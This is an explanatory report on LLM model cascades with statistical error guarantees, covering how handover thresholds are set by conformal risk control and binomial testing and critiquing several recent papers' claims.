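# Model cascades with guaranteed error rates: deferring from small models to larger models or humans

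## What is a risk-controlled cascade, and which error does it bound?

A model cascade is an ordered series of models, sometimes ending with a person, in which each stage either answers a query or passes it on. A cheap model goes first, and if its answer looks reliable enough, the cascade returns it. Otherwise the query moves to a stronger, more expensive model, and perhaps from there to a human. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) use cascades mainly to save money, because a small model gets many everyday queries right and a large one can cost several times as much.

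A risk-controlled cascade also has a statistical guarantee. Its designer chooses a maximum error rate, say 5%, and uses labelled data to set the handover rules so that the cascade stays within that limit. But a cascade has more than one error rate. The designer can measure errors as a share of the answers the models return or as a share of all queries, and can include or exclude mistakes by the human at the end. These rates can differ widely, and a bound on one can leave another almost unconstrained.

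### How a cascade runs

Each model stage produces an answer and a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. There are many ways to compute this score. For multiple-choice questions, *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text it generated. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) puts the same question to the model 16 times and counts the answers. If the model answers "A" ten times, the score for "A" is 10/16.

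The stage then compares the score with its acceptance threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the cascade returns the answer and skips the later stages. Otherwise, the stage defers by passing the query to the next stage, which produces its own answer and applies its own threshold.

Cascades differ in how they handle queries that reach the last model, and this choice determines which mistakes a guarantee counts. In the cascades that Bouchard (2026) analyses in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, the last model has no threshold and answers every query it receives. Sun and colleagues give the last model a threshold too, so some queries have no accepted answer. A fallback rule then picks the highest-scoring answer among those the models have already generated. A third option is to pass the query to a person.

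A query deferred all the way to the largest model also costs more than one sent there directly. Sun and colleagues price their three models at 1, 1.67 and 4.76 units per call, so a query that goes through all three costs about 7.4 units instead of 4.76. The cascade lowers the total cost only if enough queries stop early.

### Cascade against router

A router also spreads queries over several models, but it chooses a model before any of them has answered. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts systems by this difference in timing. A decision made before generation can use only the query and what is known about the models' prices and specialities, while one made after generation can also use the response. Recent routers represent queries and models with learned embeddings, graphs or clusters, but *RLCascadeRouter*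 (2026) points out that they all commit to a model without having seen its response.

Routers and cascades therefore depend on different predictions. A router predicts how well a model will do on a query before running it, while a cascade judges a response after the model has produced it. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) calls these ex-ante and post-hoc quality estimation. Routing fails when the ex-ante estimates are poor, even if the pool contains the right model for every query. A cascade gains little if its post-hoc estimates are poor, even when its models differ greatly in size.

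Cascades and routers each have a structural weakness too. If two models cost about the same, and one is strong in mathematics and the other in code, a cascade with the mathematics model first has to run it on every coding question before trying the coding model. A router can send each query straight to the specialist, but it can't try another model if the response is bad. Dekoninck and colleagues combine the two into "cascade routing", which can choose any model after each response. They report gains of up to 8% on RouterBench, a routing benchmark, and 14% on SWE-Bench, a set of software-repair tasks.

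Routers can also have statistical guarantees, but cascades suit such guarantees particularly well because a cascade decides whether to accept by scoring the actual answer the user would get.

### From the reject option to language models

Declining to answer is an old idea in pattern recognition. C. K. Chow worked on character-recognition machines in the 1950s, and in 1970 he published a general account of the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Under his rule, as stated in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970), the machine computes the probability of each class given an observation and rejects the observation if the highest probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, so the best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

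Classifier cascades send the cases that one classifier rejects to a second classifier. Pudil, Novovicova and colleagues (1992), in *Multistage pattern recognition with reject option*, worked out how low the cost of the later stage's measurements must be for a multistage system to beat a single stage. Alpaydin and Kaynak (1998), in *Cascading Classifiers*, built a two-stage reader of handwritten digits. A fast linear model classified the digits first, and a slow nearest-neighbour method, which compares each new digit with stored examples, handled those the linear model was unsure of. With the certainty threshold at 0.99, the slow method had to store only 7% of the training patterns and processed only 18% of the test digits. The whole system made about 1.3% of the comparisons that the slow method needs on its own. Kaynak and Alpaydin, in *MultiStage Cascading of Multiple Classifiers*, extended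 the scheme to longer sequences of increasingly complex classifiers and tested it on eight data sets.

Chen and colleagues' FrugalGPT (2023) extended the pattern to paid language-model services. According to Bouchard, the method chooses both the models and the thresholds to minimise expected cost subject to an accuracy constraint, finding the thresholds by empirical search.

Selective classification uses a single model that may answer "don't know", and studies what can be proved about the answers it does give. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set an error rate, then chose a confidence threshold to meet it. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, their classifier guaranteed at most 2% error with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the model's top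 five guesses. A risk-controlled cascade combines such a guarantee with the older idea of a second stage. Learning to defer, a related field, instead trains the rule that decides between model and expert.

### Why a confidence threshold carries no error rate

Suppose an operator sets the acceptance threshold at 0.95. If the score is the true probability that an answer is right, as Chow assumed, then each accepted answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so on average at most 5% of accepted answers will be wrong.

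Chow assumed that the machine knows these probabilities exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that exact probabilities are usually unavailable in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities contained significant errors.

The scores of language models do contain such errors. Dou and colleagues describe the models as overconfident to a degree that varies with the subject and the format of the input, and worst on the reasoning-heavy queries that would gain most from a larger model. The error rate behind a threshold depends on how queries, scores and correctness go together in actual use, which nobody knows in advance. The same 0.95 could mean 1% error on trivia and 15% on tax questions. Hence their practitioner's question has no answer on paper: "if I promise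 my users at most 5% wrong answers, what should θ be?" (θ is the threshold.)

The usual remedy is to try many thresholds on a labelled sample and keep one that works. Bouchard notes that existing studies mostly treat thresholds as settings to tune in this way. Tuning uses evidence about errors, but it treats the error rate in the sample as the true rate. Suppose the operator finds a threshold at which the model accepts 200 answers and gets eight wrong, an observed error rate of 4%. A model whose true error rate is 6% would get eight or fewer wrong about 15% of the time. The operator has also tried dozens of thresholds and kept the best one, which makes a lucky result even more likely.

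Geifman and El-Yaniv ask only that the score rank more reliable answers higher. It need not be a probability, as long as something else links it to an error rate. A model that reports 0.99 for nearly everything can still be useful if its wrong answers mostly get 0.98. Their theorem holds even when the ranking is bad, although the bound may then be far from the error rate the user asked for.

### What the labelled data add

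The link comes from a calibration set, a group of queries with known answers that the designer keeps out of the training data and uses to set the thresholds. Alpaydin and Kaynak gave the reason for this separation in 1998. A flexible model can be highly confident about everything it trained on, so its confidence on that data is no evidence of where to trust it.

Calibration queries must resemble future ones to be informative about them, and the standard assumption is that they are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration queries together with the future query would not change their joint distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that queries are drawn independently from one fixed population.

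If 999 calibration queries and one new query are exchangeable, and we rank all 1,000 by some score with no ties, the new query is equally likely to land at any rank. It therefore has exactly a 5% chance of being among the 50 worst. This holds for any model and any distribution of scores, and it doesn't require an infinite number of queries. It stops holding when the new query comes from a different distribution, for instance because a product calibrated on English questions has launched in Brazil and now receives questions in Portuguese.

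Such arguments support two kinds of guarantee, which are easy to confuse. If 1,000 teams each drew their own calibration set from the same population and set up the same cascade with a 5% error target, chance differences between the sets would lead to different thresholds and therefore different true error rates.

- A *marginal guarantee* bounds the average over the teams. If half of them end up with 2% error and half with 8%, the average is 5% and the guarantee holds.
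- A *high-probability guarantee* limits how many teams may miss the target. It has a second parameter, delta. With delta at 0.05, at most 50 of the 1,000 teams (in expectation) may have a true error rate above 5%.

The cascades of Dou and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues have marginal guarantees. The classifier of Geifman and El-Yaniv has a high-probability guarantee, with delta set to 0.001 in their experiments. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the result for months depends on a single calibration draw, and would probably prefer the high-probability guarantee. Since no error rate exceeds 100%, a 5% bound that fails for at most a fraction delta of calibration draws implies an average error rate of at most 5% plus delta. Conversely, an average of 5% only ensures that no more than half of calibration draws give an error rate of 10% or above.

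In this report, *coverage* is the share of all queries that the models answer without abstaining or calling a human. In conformal prediction, the statistical method behind several of these cascades, it means the probability that a prediction set (a set of candidate answers) contains the right answer. Dou and colleagues use the word in this second sense.

### Three error rates from 1,000 queries

Consider a cascade with a small model, a large model and a human, and send 1,000 queries through it.

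| Stage | Queries that reach it | Answers it returns | Wrong | Error rate among its answers | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 2.1 points |
| Large model | 300 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 1.2 points |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 0.5 points |

The two models together accept 900 queries, so coverage is 90%, and they get 33 of them wrong. There are three reasonable ways to state the cascade's error rate.

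*Accepted-error risk* is the probability that a model stage accepts a random query and answers it wrongly. It is measured over all queries, so here it is 33/1,000 = 3.3%. *Selective error rate* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 33/900 = 3.67%. *System error* is the share of all queries answered wrongly by a model or the human, which is (21 + 12 + 5)/1,000 = 3.8%.

The large model errs on 6% of the queries it accepts, twice the small model's rate. It adds only 1.2 percentage points to the error rate over all queries, compared with 2.1 from the small model, because it accepts far fewer queries. The 6% doesn't show that the large model is weaker, since it sees only the 300 queries on which the small model was unsure. Sun and colleagues give a starker example, in which a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong. Its error rate is 20% among accepted answers, but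 it adds only 2 percentage points to the risk over all queries.

A query counts against a stage if it reaches that stage, clears the threshold there and gets a wrong answer. At most one stage accepts each query, so no mistake is counted twice and the contributions add up exactly: 2.1 + 1.2 = 3.3. Selective error rates have to be averaged instead, weighted by how many answers each model gave, which combines the 3% and the 6% into 3.67%. This is why Sun and colleagues use accepted-error risk to divide an error budget, the total error rate the user allows, among stages.

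The first two measures obey a simple identity:

accepted-error risk = selective error rate × coverage

In this example, accepted-error risk is 3.67% × 0.9 = 3.3%. Coverage never exceeds one, so a bound on the selective error rate also bounds accepted-error risk, but the reverse does not hold. If the models accepted only 50 of the 1,000 queries and got 33 of those wrong, accepted-error risk would still be 3.3%, even though 66% of the machine answers would be wrong. A cascade can also reduce accepted-error risk to zero by accepting nothing.

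Methods differ in which of these they bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the selective error rate. Dou and colleagues bound accepted-error risk, the probability that the cascade accepts an answer and the answer is wrong. Their guarantee does not cover answers from the fallback path, though they report that fallbacks are rare in practice. Sun and colleagues also bound accepted-error risk, and under their definition a fallback answer adds nothing to it, even if the answer is wrong. If their cascade fails its statistical check and a substitute policy takes over, the bounded quantity is therefore zero no matter how badly the substitute performs. The mathematics is sound, but the bound does not limit the error of the whole system.

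The gap shows up in the paper's results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. One variant of the cascade, tested without a formal guarantee, had an accepted-error risk of 9.3%, while the largest model alone, Qwen3-14B, got 11.7% of the questions wrong. But the variant's system error was 13.3%, because the fallback rule returned more wrong answers after every stage had declined. On the 300 test questions, the variant made 40 mistakes and the large model made 35, a difference too small to rank the two systems. The accepted-error risk, which is the measure the paper's theory addresses, leaves out 12 of the variant's 40 mistakes.

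### What a designer may want

These measures correspond to different promises, and who is relying on the cascade settles which one is needed.

Someone who receives an answer marked as machine-generated, and may act on it without checking, needs a low selective error rate, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. An accepted-error risk of 1% across all queries does not guarantee this. If the models answer only 2% of queries, half of those answers could be wrong.

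An operator who is responsible for mistakes across a whole workload wants few errors *over all queries*. If deferred queries go to someone the operator already trusts or audits separately, the operator should bound accepted-error risk, because it isolates the harm that automation adds. If nobody checks the last stage, only a bound on system error is enough.

A designer may also want *little loss against always using the strongest stage*. A firm that already sends every query to its best model, or to its staff, would naturally want this from a cheaper cascade. The table above doesn't show this loss, because the human answered only the 100 hardest queries, getting 5% wrong, and we don't know how the same person would have done on the other 900. If the human would have made 20 mistakes on the full thousand, the cascade's 38 represent a loss of 1.8 percentage points. If the human would have made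 50, the cascade is 1.2 points better than the human alone. Bouchard explains that passing a query on helps only when the current model is wrong and the later answer is right, and does harm when the reverse is true. To measure the loss, the designer needs labelled queries that the strongest stage has also answered, including ones it would never see in normal operation.

The choice of comparison also changes how good a cascade looks. Bouchard compares two-model cascades with the best single model available for the same budget, and finds average gains of 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points across five benchmarks and nine kinds of score. Sun and colleagues' baselines include the largest model, with no budget limit. It reached 88.3% accuracy on MMLU, against 83.3% for their certified cascade, which cost about 41% as much to run. The cascade passed all its risk checks, but those checks allowed up to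 45% accepted errors, so passing them did not rule out a five-point loss of accuracy.

A cascade with a small loss can still make many errors. If the strongest stage is wrong on 30% of queries, a cascade that matches it perfectly is also wrong on 30%.

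## How is one handover threshold set so that the error bound holds?

When a single model either answers or defers each query, the designer has to choose one acceptance threshold. The aim is to use only a calibration set to find the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit.

The two standard procedures for setting the threshold are conformal risk control and exact binomial testing. Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee on accepted-error risk, the fraction of all queries that receive a wrong accepted answer. Exact binomial testing gives a high-probability guarantee on the selective error rate, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

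### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing a setting when the loss is bounded and never increases as the setting gets stricter. Here the setting is the threshold, and a query's loss is 1 if the model accepts a wrong answer to it and 0 otherwise. This loss never increases as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold can defer more wrong answers but never accepts new ones.

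Let n be the number of calibration queries, and m the number of them on which the model accepts a wrong answer at a given threshold. The threshold qualifies if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha

where alpha is the error limit, and the designer deploys the lowest qualifying threshold. With n = 500 and alpha = 5%, m + 1 can be at most 25.05, so the rule permits up to 24 accepted errors, or 4.8% of the sample. If no threshold qualifies, the model defers everything.

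The extra 1 stands for the future query, which the rule counts as an error in advance. With 500 queries this has very little effect, but it sets a minimum sample size. Sun and colleagues point out that the check fails even with zero errors if alpha is below 1/(n + 1). A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 calibration queries, and a 1% limit needs 99.

The proof compares the designer's threshold with an oracle threshold, which nobody could compute in practice because it depends on the future query and its right answer as well as the n labelled queries. The oracle threshold is the lowest one at which accepted errors make up at most a fraction alpha of all n + 1 queries.

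1. The designer's threshold is at least as strict as the oracle's. If a threshold qualifies under the designer's rule, then m + 1 ≤ alpha × (n + 1). The future query can add at most one error to m, so the same threshold also satisfies the oracle. The oracle's lowest threshold can't be higher than the designer's.
2. The future query's loss at the designer's threshold is therefore no larger than at the oracle's, since the loss can only fall as the threshold rises.
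3. The oracle's threshold depends on the n + 1 queries as a group, and not on which of them is the future one. Under exchangeability, the future query is equally likely to be any member of the group. Its chance of being an accepted error at the oracle's threshold is the number of such errors divided by n + 1, which is at most alpha.

So the probability that the deployed model accepts a wrong answer to the future query is at most alpha. With 500 calibration queries, the group of 501 contains at most 25 accepted errors at the oracle's threshold, and 25/501 is 4.99%. (The argument needs a lowest qualifying threshold to exist, which is automatic if the designer chooses from a finite list that includes "accept nothing".)

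The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the model or the score. The error bound holds even if the score is useless, but the threshold is then so high that the model answers very little. The rule is also not much stricter than the limit requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when scores are continuous and accepting everything would break the limit, the average risk is at least alpha − 2/(n + 1), which is 4.6% in the example.

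The proof uses the falling loss in step 2. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a falling loss makes the choice of threshold stable when one query joins or leaves the data, and that this stability is enough to control the risk. Sun and colleagues instead choose the threshold on other data and use (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ alpha only as a pass-or-fail check on fresh queries. Since the check doesn't select the threshold, it doesn't matter how the loss changes from one threshold to the next.

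### From the average to one deployment

A marginal guarantee averages over calibration draws, and a single draw can differ from that average. Suppose queries are independent, and consider the threshold whose true accepted-error risk is exactly 5%. If it produces 24 or fewer errors among the 500 calibration queries, it qualifies, and the designer ends up with a lower threshold whose true risk is above 5%. The expected number of errors is 25, and under the binomial distribution the chance of 24 or fewer is about 47%.

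Nearly half of calibration draws therefore produce a model whose true risk exceeds the limit. Most exceed it only slightly, but about one draw in ten gives a true risk above 6.3%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show this pattern. They set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses, calibrated on 1,000 images, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Some of that spread is noise from the 781 test images, but a mean so close to the limit implies that many splits exceeded it. With 4,000 calibration images on a different task, the standard deviation was 0.52 points.

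An operator who wants 90% confidence that *this* model's accepted-error risk is below 5% can allow at most 18 accepted errors among the 500 calibration queries, instead of 24. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of seeing 18 or fewer would be about 9%.

### Why the selective error rate needs another test

Conformal risk control doesn't carry over to the selective error rate, because that rate can rise as the threshold rises. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 accepts 100 answers, four of them wrong, and a threshold of 0.95 accepts 50, three of them wrong. The stricter threshold defers 49 right answers and only one wrong one, so the error rate among accepted answers rises from 4% to 6%.

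Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some losses that don't fall steadily, their rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the user sets. They suggest replacing each loss with its worst value over all stricter thresholds. This restores the guarantee but works well only if the original loss already fell almost steadily.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that a large enough calibration set also limits the excess over alpha. If the designer picks from m thresholds (m is now the length of the list), the excess is of the order of √(log(m)/n). For 1,000 thresholds and 500 queries, that expression is about 0.12 before any constant. An excess of that size would be more than twice a 5% limit, so the designer needs a test built for ratios.

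### The exact binomial test

Fix one threshold. The model accepts some number of calibration answers, a, of which k are wrong. If the calibration queries are independent draws and the true selective error rate is R, then k follows a binomial distribution with a trials and error probability R. The designer computes how likely k or fewer errors would be if the true rate were exactly alpha, and certifies the threshold if that probability is at most delta:

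P(Binomial(a, alpha) ≤ k) ≤ delta

A bad threshold, meaning one for which R is above alpha, passes with probability at most delta. For each number of accepted answers a, there is a largest number of errors that still passes. By construction, the chance of that many errors or fewer is at most delta when the true error rate is exactly alpha, and it is lower when the true rate is higher. The value of a is random, but the bound holds for every a and so also on average, as Geifman and El-Yaniv show in their proof.

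An equivalent method computes an upper bound on the error rate and compares it with alpha. The bound is the rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly delta. Geifman and El-Yaniv take it from a 1992 result by Gascuel and Caraux and describe it as the tightest numerical bound available in this setting. Textbook formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality approximate it and lose some precision.

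Suppose the model accepts 300 answers, alpha is 5% and delta is 0.1. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of nine or fewer errors would be 6.5%, and the chance of ten or fewer would be 11.2%. The threshold therefore passes only with nine or fewer errors, because the chance must be no more than delta, or 10%. With nine errors, the observed error rate is 3% and the upper bound on the true rate is 4.7%.

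With no errors, the condition becomes (1 − alpha)^a ≤ delta. The smallest a that satisfies it is 45 for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit.

| Accepted calibration answers | Errors allowed for a 5% limit | Errors allowed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 100 | 1 | cannot pass |
| 230 | 6 | 0 |
| 300 | 9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5 |

*All values are for delta = 0.1.*

These counts include only accepted answers, so the designer has to label more queries than that. If the model accepts 30% of queries at the threshold in question, 230 accepted answers require about 770 labelled queries. Reducing delta tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, only doubles the number of error-free answers required, to 90 for a 5% limit and 459 for a 1% limit. Reducing alpha from 5% to 1% multiplies the number by five.

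A model passes reliably only if its true selective error rate is well below the limit. At a true rate of 3%, a model has about a 59% chance of making nine or fewer errors in 300 answers. At 2%, the chance is about 92%.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The binomial test is valid for one threshold chosen in advance, but not for a search over many. If each of 1,000 bad thresholds had a 10% chance of passing, the search could easily find one that passed by luck. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides delta by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds and delta = 0.1, each test uses 0.0001 in place of delta, so a threshold that accepts 300 answers passes only if at most two of them are wrong, instead of nine.

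*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this loss with fixed-sequence testing, a method from clinical trials. The designer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration data, then tests them in that order, each at the full delta. Testing stops at the first failure, and the designer deploys the last threshold that passed.

Here is an invented run on 500 calibration queries, with a 5% limit and delta = 0.1:

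| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 2.3% | pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% | pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% | pass |
| 0.85 | 360 | 14 | 3.9% | 5.5% | fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 430 | 14 | 3.3% | 4.6% | not tested |

The designer deploys 0.90. The procedure stops when 0.85 fails, so it never tests 0.80, which would have passed on its own. Skipping the failure at 0.85 would void the guarantee. Conformal risk control bounds a different error and would permit 0.80 on the same data, because 14 accepted errors are well below its limit of 24.

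Each threshold can be tested at the full delta because the procedure stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true selective error rate exceeds alpha. The position of the first bad threshold on the list is fixed before anyone draws the calibration data, though the designer doesn't know it. To certify any bad threshold, the procedure must certify this one, which happens with probability at most delta. The probability of certifying any bad threshold is therefore also at most delta, however long the list is.

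This argument holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. A steady rise only helps the search reach lower thresholds, because the procedure is then less likely to stop at a bad threshold that has good ones below it.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use the same procedure for language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. They prove that the upper bound is valid at any single threshold, then apply it to the threshold that the search selected. That step needs the argument about the first bad threshold, which they leave out. The result is still correct for a list of thresholds fixed in advance.

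The designer also has to fix the order of the thresholds in advance and avoid starting with one that is too strict. An extremely strict threshold may accept so few answers that it can't pass, and the procedure then stops without certifying any threshold. In their experiment on ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. That minimum was enough for their 15% error limit, but for a 5% limit the list should start at a threshold that the designer expects to accept well over 45 answers. They also allow several starting points and divide delta among them.

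Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use a binary search. They start at the middle calibration score and move to a looser threshold after a pass or a stricter one after a failure. With 500 calibration queries this takes nine steps, so each test runs at level delta/9. At delta = 0.1 and a 5% error limit, a threshold that accepts 300 answers then passes with at most six errors. Fixed-sequence testing allows nine, and the Bonferroni correction over 1,000 thresholds allows two.

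Their proof sketch treats each step's threshold as fixed, though the search picks it using the sample's scores and earlier results. For a fixed list of thresholds, the division by nine is valid if the true error rate rises steadily as the threshold falls. If a good threshold fails its test by chance, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are also good. So until a bad threshold first passes its test, the only bad thresholds the search can reach are those it would test if every result were correct, and there are at most nine of these.

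Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, also warrant caution. At a 1% error limit, the classifier answered 78% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong, against 0.79% on the sample used to choose the threshold. Test error was higher than sample error at five of the six reported limits, as expected when the threshold is chosen by searching that sample. But the stated bound of 0.99% doesn't fit the stated delta of 0.001. The sample had about 31 errors in 3,900 accepted answers, which gives an upper bound near 1.5% once delta is divided among the 13 steps of the search. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to a delta of roughly 0.12. The theorem doesn't depend on these figures, but they are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

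### What the operator of one model can rely on

Under fixed-sequence testing with delta = 0.1, at least 90% of calibration draws yield either a threshold whose true selective error rate is within the limit or no certified threshold. An operator can't tell from the calibration data whether their threshold's true error rate exceeds the limit, but can make this less likely by choosing a smaller delta, a setting that conformal risk control lacks.

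The guarantee covers the long-run error rate, so individual batches will vary. A model with a true selective error rate of 4% gets more than ten answers wrong in about 18% of batches of 200. The guarantee also applies to the population as a whole, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn in *Learn then Test* that all the errors may fall in one subgroup, such as a single type of query or the users of one language. Both procedures assume that future queries come from the same population as the calibration set, which may stop being true after launch.

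The designer can choose any of the certified thresholds, even by looking at the same data again, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. But each new confidence score tried after a failure adds its own chance of a false pass, so three attempts at delta = 0.1 can have a combined chance of up to 30%.

### Calibrated probabilities without a bound

Instead of testing thresholds, a designer could try to calibrate the scores so that answers given a 5% chance of error are wrong 5% of the time. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) does this for a cascade of two language models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, that extract camera settings from photo-search queries.

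The method first measures how far the small model's top-scoring next token is ahead of the second-highest, averaged over the answer. It then converts this margin into an error probability using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses direction. It tries several thresholds on a separate validation set and, among those that meet the accuracy target, keeps the one that hands over the fewest queries.

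Kotte proves that a threshold on the calibrated probability is the cheapest policy among those that use only this margin. The theorem assumes that deferring a query costs more than not deferring it, that the large model's accuracy doesn't depend on which queries it receives, and that the error probabilities are exactly right. A finite calibration set can't give exact probabilities. In Kotte's analysis, the average calibration error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

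On this workload, calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error rates from 12 to 3 percentage points. Kotte measured the gap on the same data used to fit the curve, which tends to make it look smaller. Even if the true average were 3 points, the small model kept only about 47% of the queries, and if the whole gap fell on those, their error rate could be 6 points higher than predicted.

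The threshold has no safety margin either. The method picks the cheapest threshold whose observed accuracy on the validation set reaches the target, so the observed accuracy will usually only just meet it. True accuracy could then fall below the target. The shortfall is probably small with 15,000 validation queries, as here, but could be several points with 500. The method gives no probability that the target holds.

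Jung and colleagues measured how often such shortcuts fail. In each of 1,000 random splits of the data, they calibrated on 500 examples and checked whether the judges' agreement with people reached the target on the rest.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trusting its stated probabilities | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that meets the target in the sample | 47.5% | 54.4% |
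| Three-model cascade with fixed-sequence testing, delta = 0.1 | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Choosing the threshold by its observed error rate worked about half the time, as expected when that rate is right at the limit. The tested cascade met its 90% guarantee on both data sets. On the chatbot answers, it judged 63.2% of cases, slightly more than the 60.9% judged with the GPT-4 threshold that failed almost half the time, but the cascade could also use two other models.

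Calibration and testing can be combined, for example by adding a binomial test at the end of Kotte's method. But with a single threshold, recalibration contributes little. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so a threshold on the calibrated probability accepts the same queries as some threshold on the raw margin, apart from ties. Kotte reports a cost of 2.08 units per query, against 2.18 for a conformal baseline that uses the raw margin at the same accuracy. Since both methods rank the queries in the same order, the difference must come from ties, rounding or where each method placed its threshold.

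The 31% saving that Kotte reports over using the large model alone is also too high, because the cost formula omits the small model's run on deferred queries. That run is needed to produce the margin. The reported costs imply that the cascade deferred about 53% of queries. Including both runs raises the cascade's cost from 2.08 to about 2.6 units, against 3.02 for the large model alone, and reduces the saving to about 13%.

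## Can every stage be held to the same error rate?

A cascade of several models needs a threshold for each one, and each later model receives only the queries that the earlier ones did not answer. Jung and colleagues extend fixed-sequence testing to this case with Cascaded Selective Evaluation (ICLR 2025). Every model must meet the same limit on its selective error rate (the share of its accepted answers that are wrong), so the whole cascade meets that limit too.

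Their models act as judges, predicting which of two chatbot answers or summaries people would prefer. Developers often need to know this, but asking people about a million pairs is impractical. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the human choice, or from the majority's choice where several people labelled the pair. A judge that isn't confident enough passes the pair to the next judge. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the cascade abstains.

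### Calibrating one judge after another

The designer picks an error limit alpha and a failure probability delta, and lists the judges from cheapest to strongest. With three judges, calibration runs as follows:

1. Run the first judge on the whole calibration set and find its threshold with the fixed-sequence binomial test, using delta/3 in place of delta.
2. Remove the pairs that the first judge accepts at this threshold.
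3. Calibrate the second judge on the remaining pairs, with the same alpha and again delta/3, then remove the pairs it accepts.
4. Calibrate the third judge on what is left.

The removal matters because a judge's error rate depends on which pairs it receives. In one experiment, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all chatbot pairs, but it may do worse on pairs that two other judges found too close to call. A threshold calibrated on all pairs would not guarantee the error rate on the pairs that reach GPT-4.

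The proof that the cascade meets the limit is short. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the judges' selective error rates on the pairs that reach them, and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of all accepted verdicts that come from each judge. Exactly one judge makes each accepted verdict, so the shares add up to one and

R(cascade) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If all three rates are at most alpha, the cascade's rate is too.

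For each judge, the probability that calibration certifies a threshold with a true error rate above alpha is at most delta/3. The probability that this happens for at least one of the three judges is at most the sum of these bounds, delta, even if the failures are not independent.

So the designer divides delta among the judges but gives each of them the full alpha. Dividing delta requires few extra verdicts. With alpha at 10% and delta at 0.1, a single judge can pass with 22 accepted verdicts and no errors, while each judge in a cascade of three needs 33.

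The equal limit also reduces coverage because a low error rate at one stage can't offset a higher rate at another. In the earlier example with 1,000 queries, the small model erred on 3% of its accepted answers and the large one on 6%, or 3.67% overall. That cascade is well within a 5% limit, but this method would require a stricter threshold for the large model because its own rate is above 5%. Later judges also have the hardest pairs and the fewest calibration examples. If a judge can't meet the limit at any threshold, it accepts nothing, even if the earlier judges' error rates are far below the limit.

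### The reused calibration data

The proof assumes that each judge's own guarantee holds. For the second judge, this needs an argument that Jung and colleagues don't give.

The binomial test assumes that the calibration pairs are independent draws from the population the judge will evaluate. For the second judge, that population is the pairs the first judge defers. The deferred calibration pairs would meet this assumption if the first threshold were fixed in advance, but the designer chose it using labels from the same calibration set. Jung and colleagues assert the guarantee for each judge on the filtered data without discussing this reuse. Their published argument therefore covers only cascades whose earlier thresholds were set on other data.

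The reuse affects only some of the deferred queries. In the previous section's invented run, the threshold 0.90 passed with nine errors among 300 accepted answers, and 0.85 failed with 14 among 360. The test used the labels of those 360 queries but not of the other 140, so the 140 are an ordinary sample of queries that score below 0.85.

The first model made five errors on the 60 queries that scored between 0.85 and 0.90. If it had made only three, a threshold of 0.85 would have passed and the first model would have kept all 60. These queries reach the second model partly because the first model, by chance, made more errors on them than expected.

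Whether this makes the second judge look better or worse depends on how the judges' errors are related. If both tend to fail on the same pairs, the second judge looks worse than it is, and its threshold is conservative. But when there are only two possible verdicts and the judges disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the first judge happens to make more errors than usual on those pairs, the second makes fewer, and its error rate looks too low.

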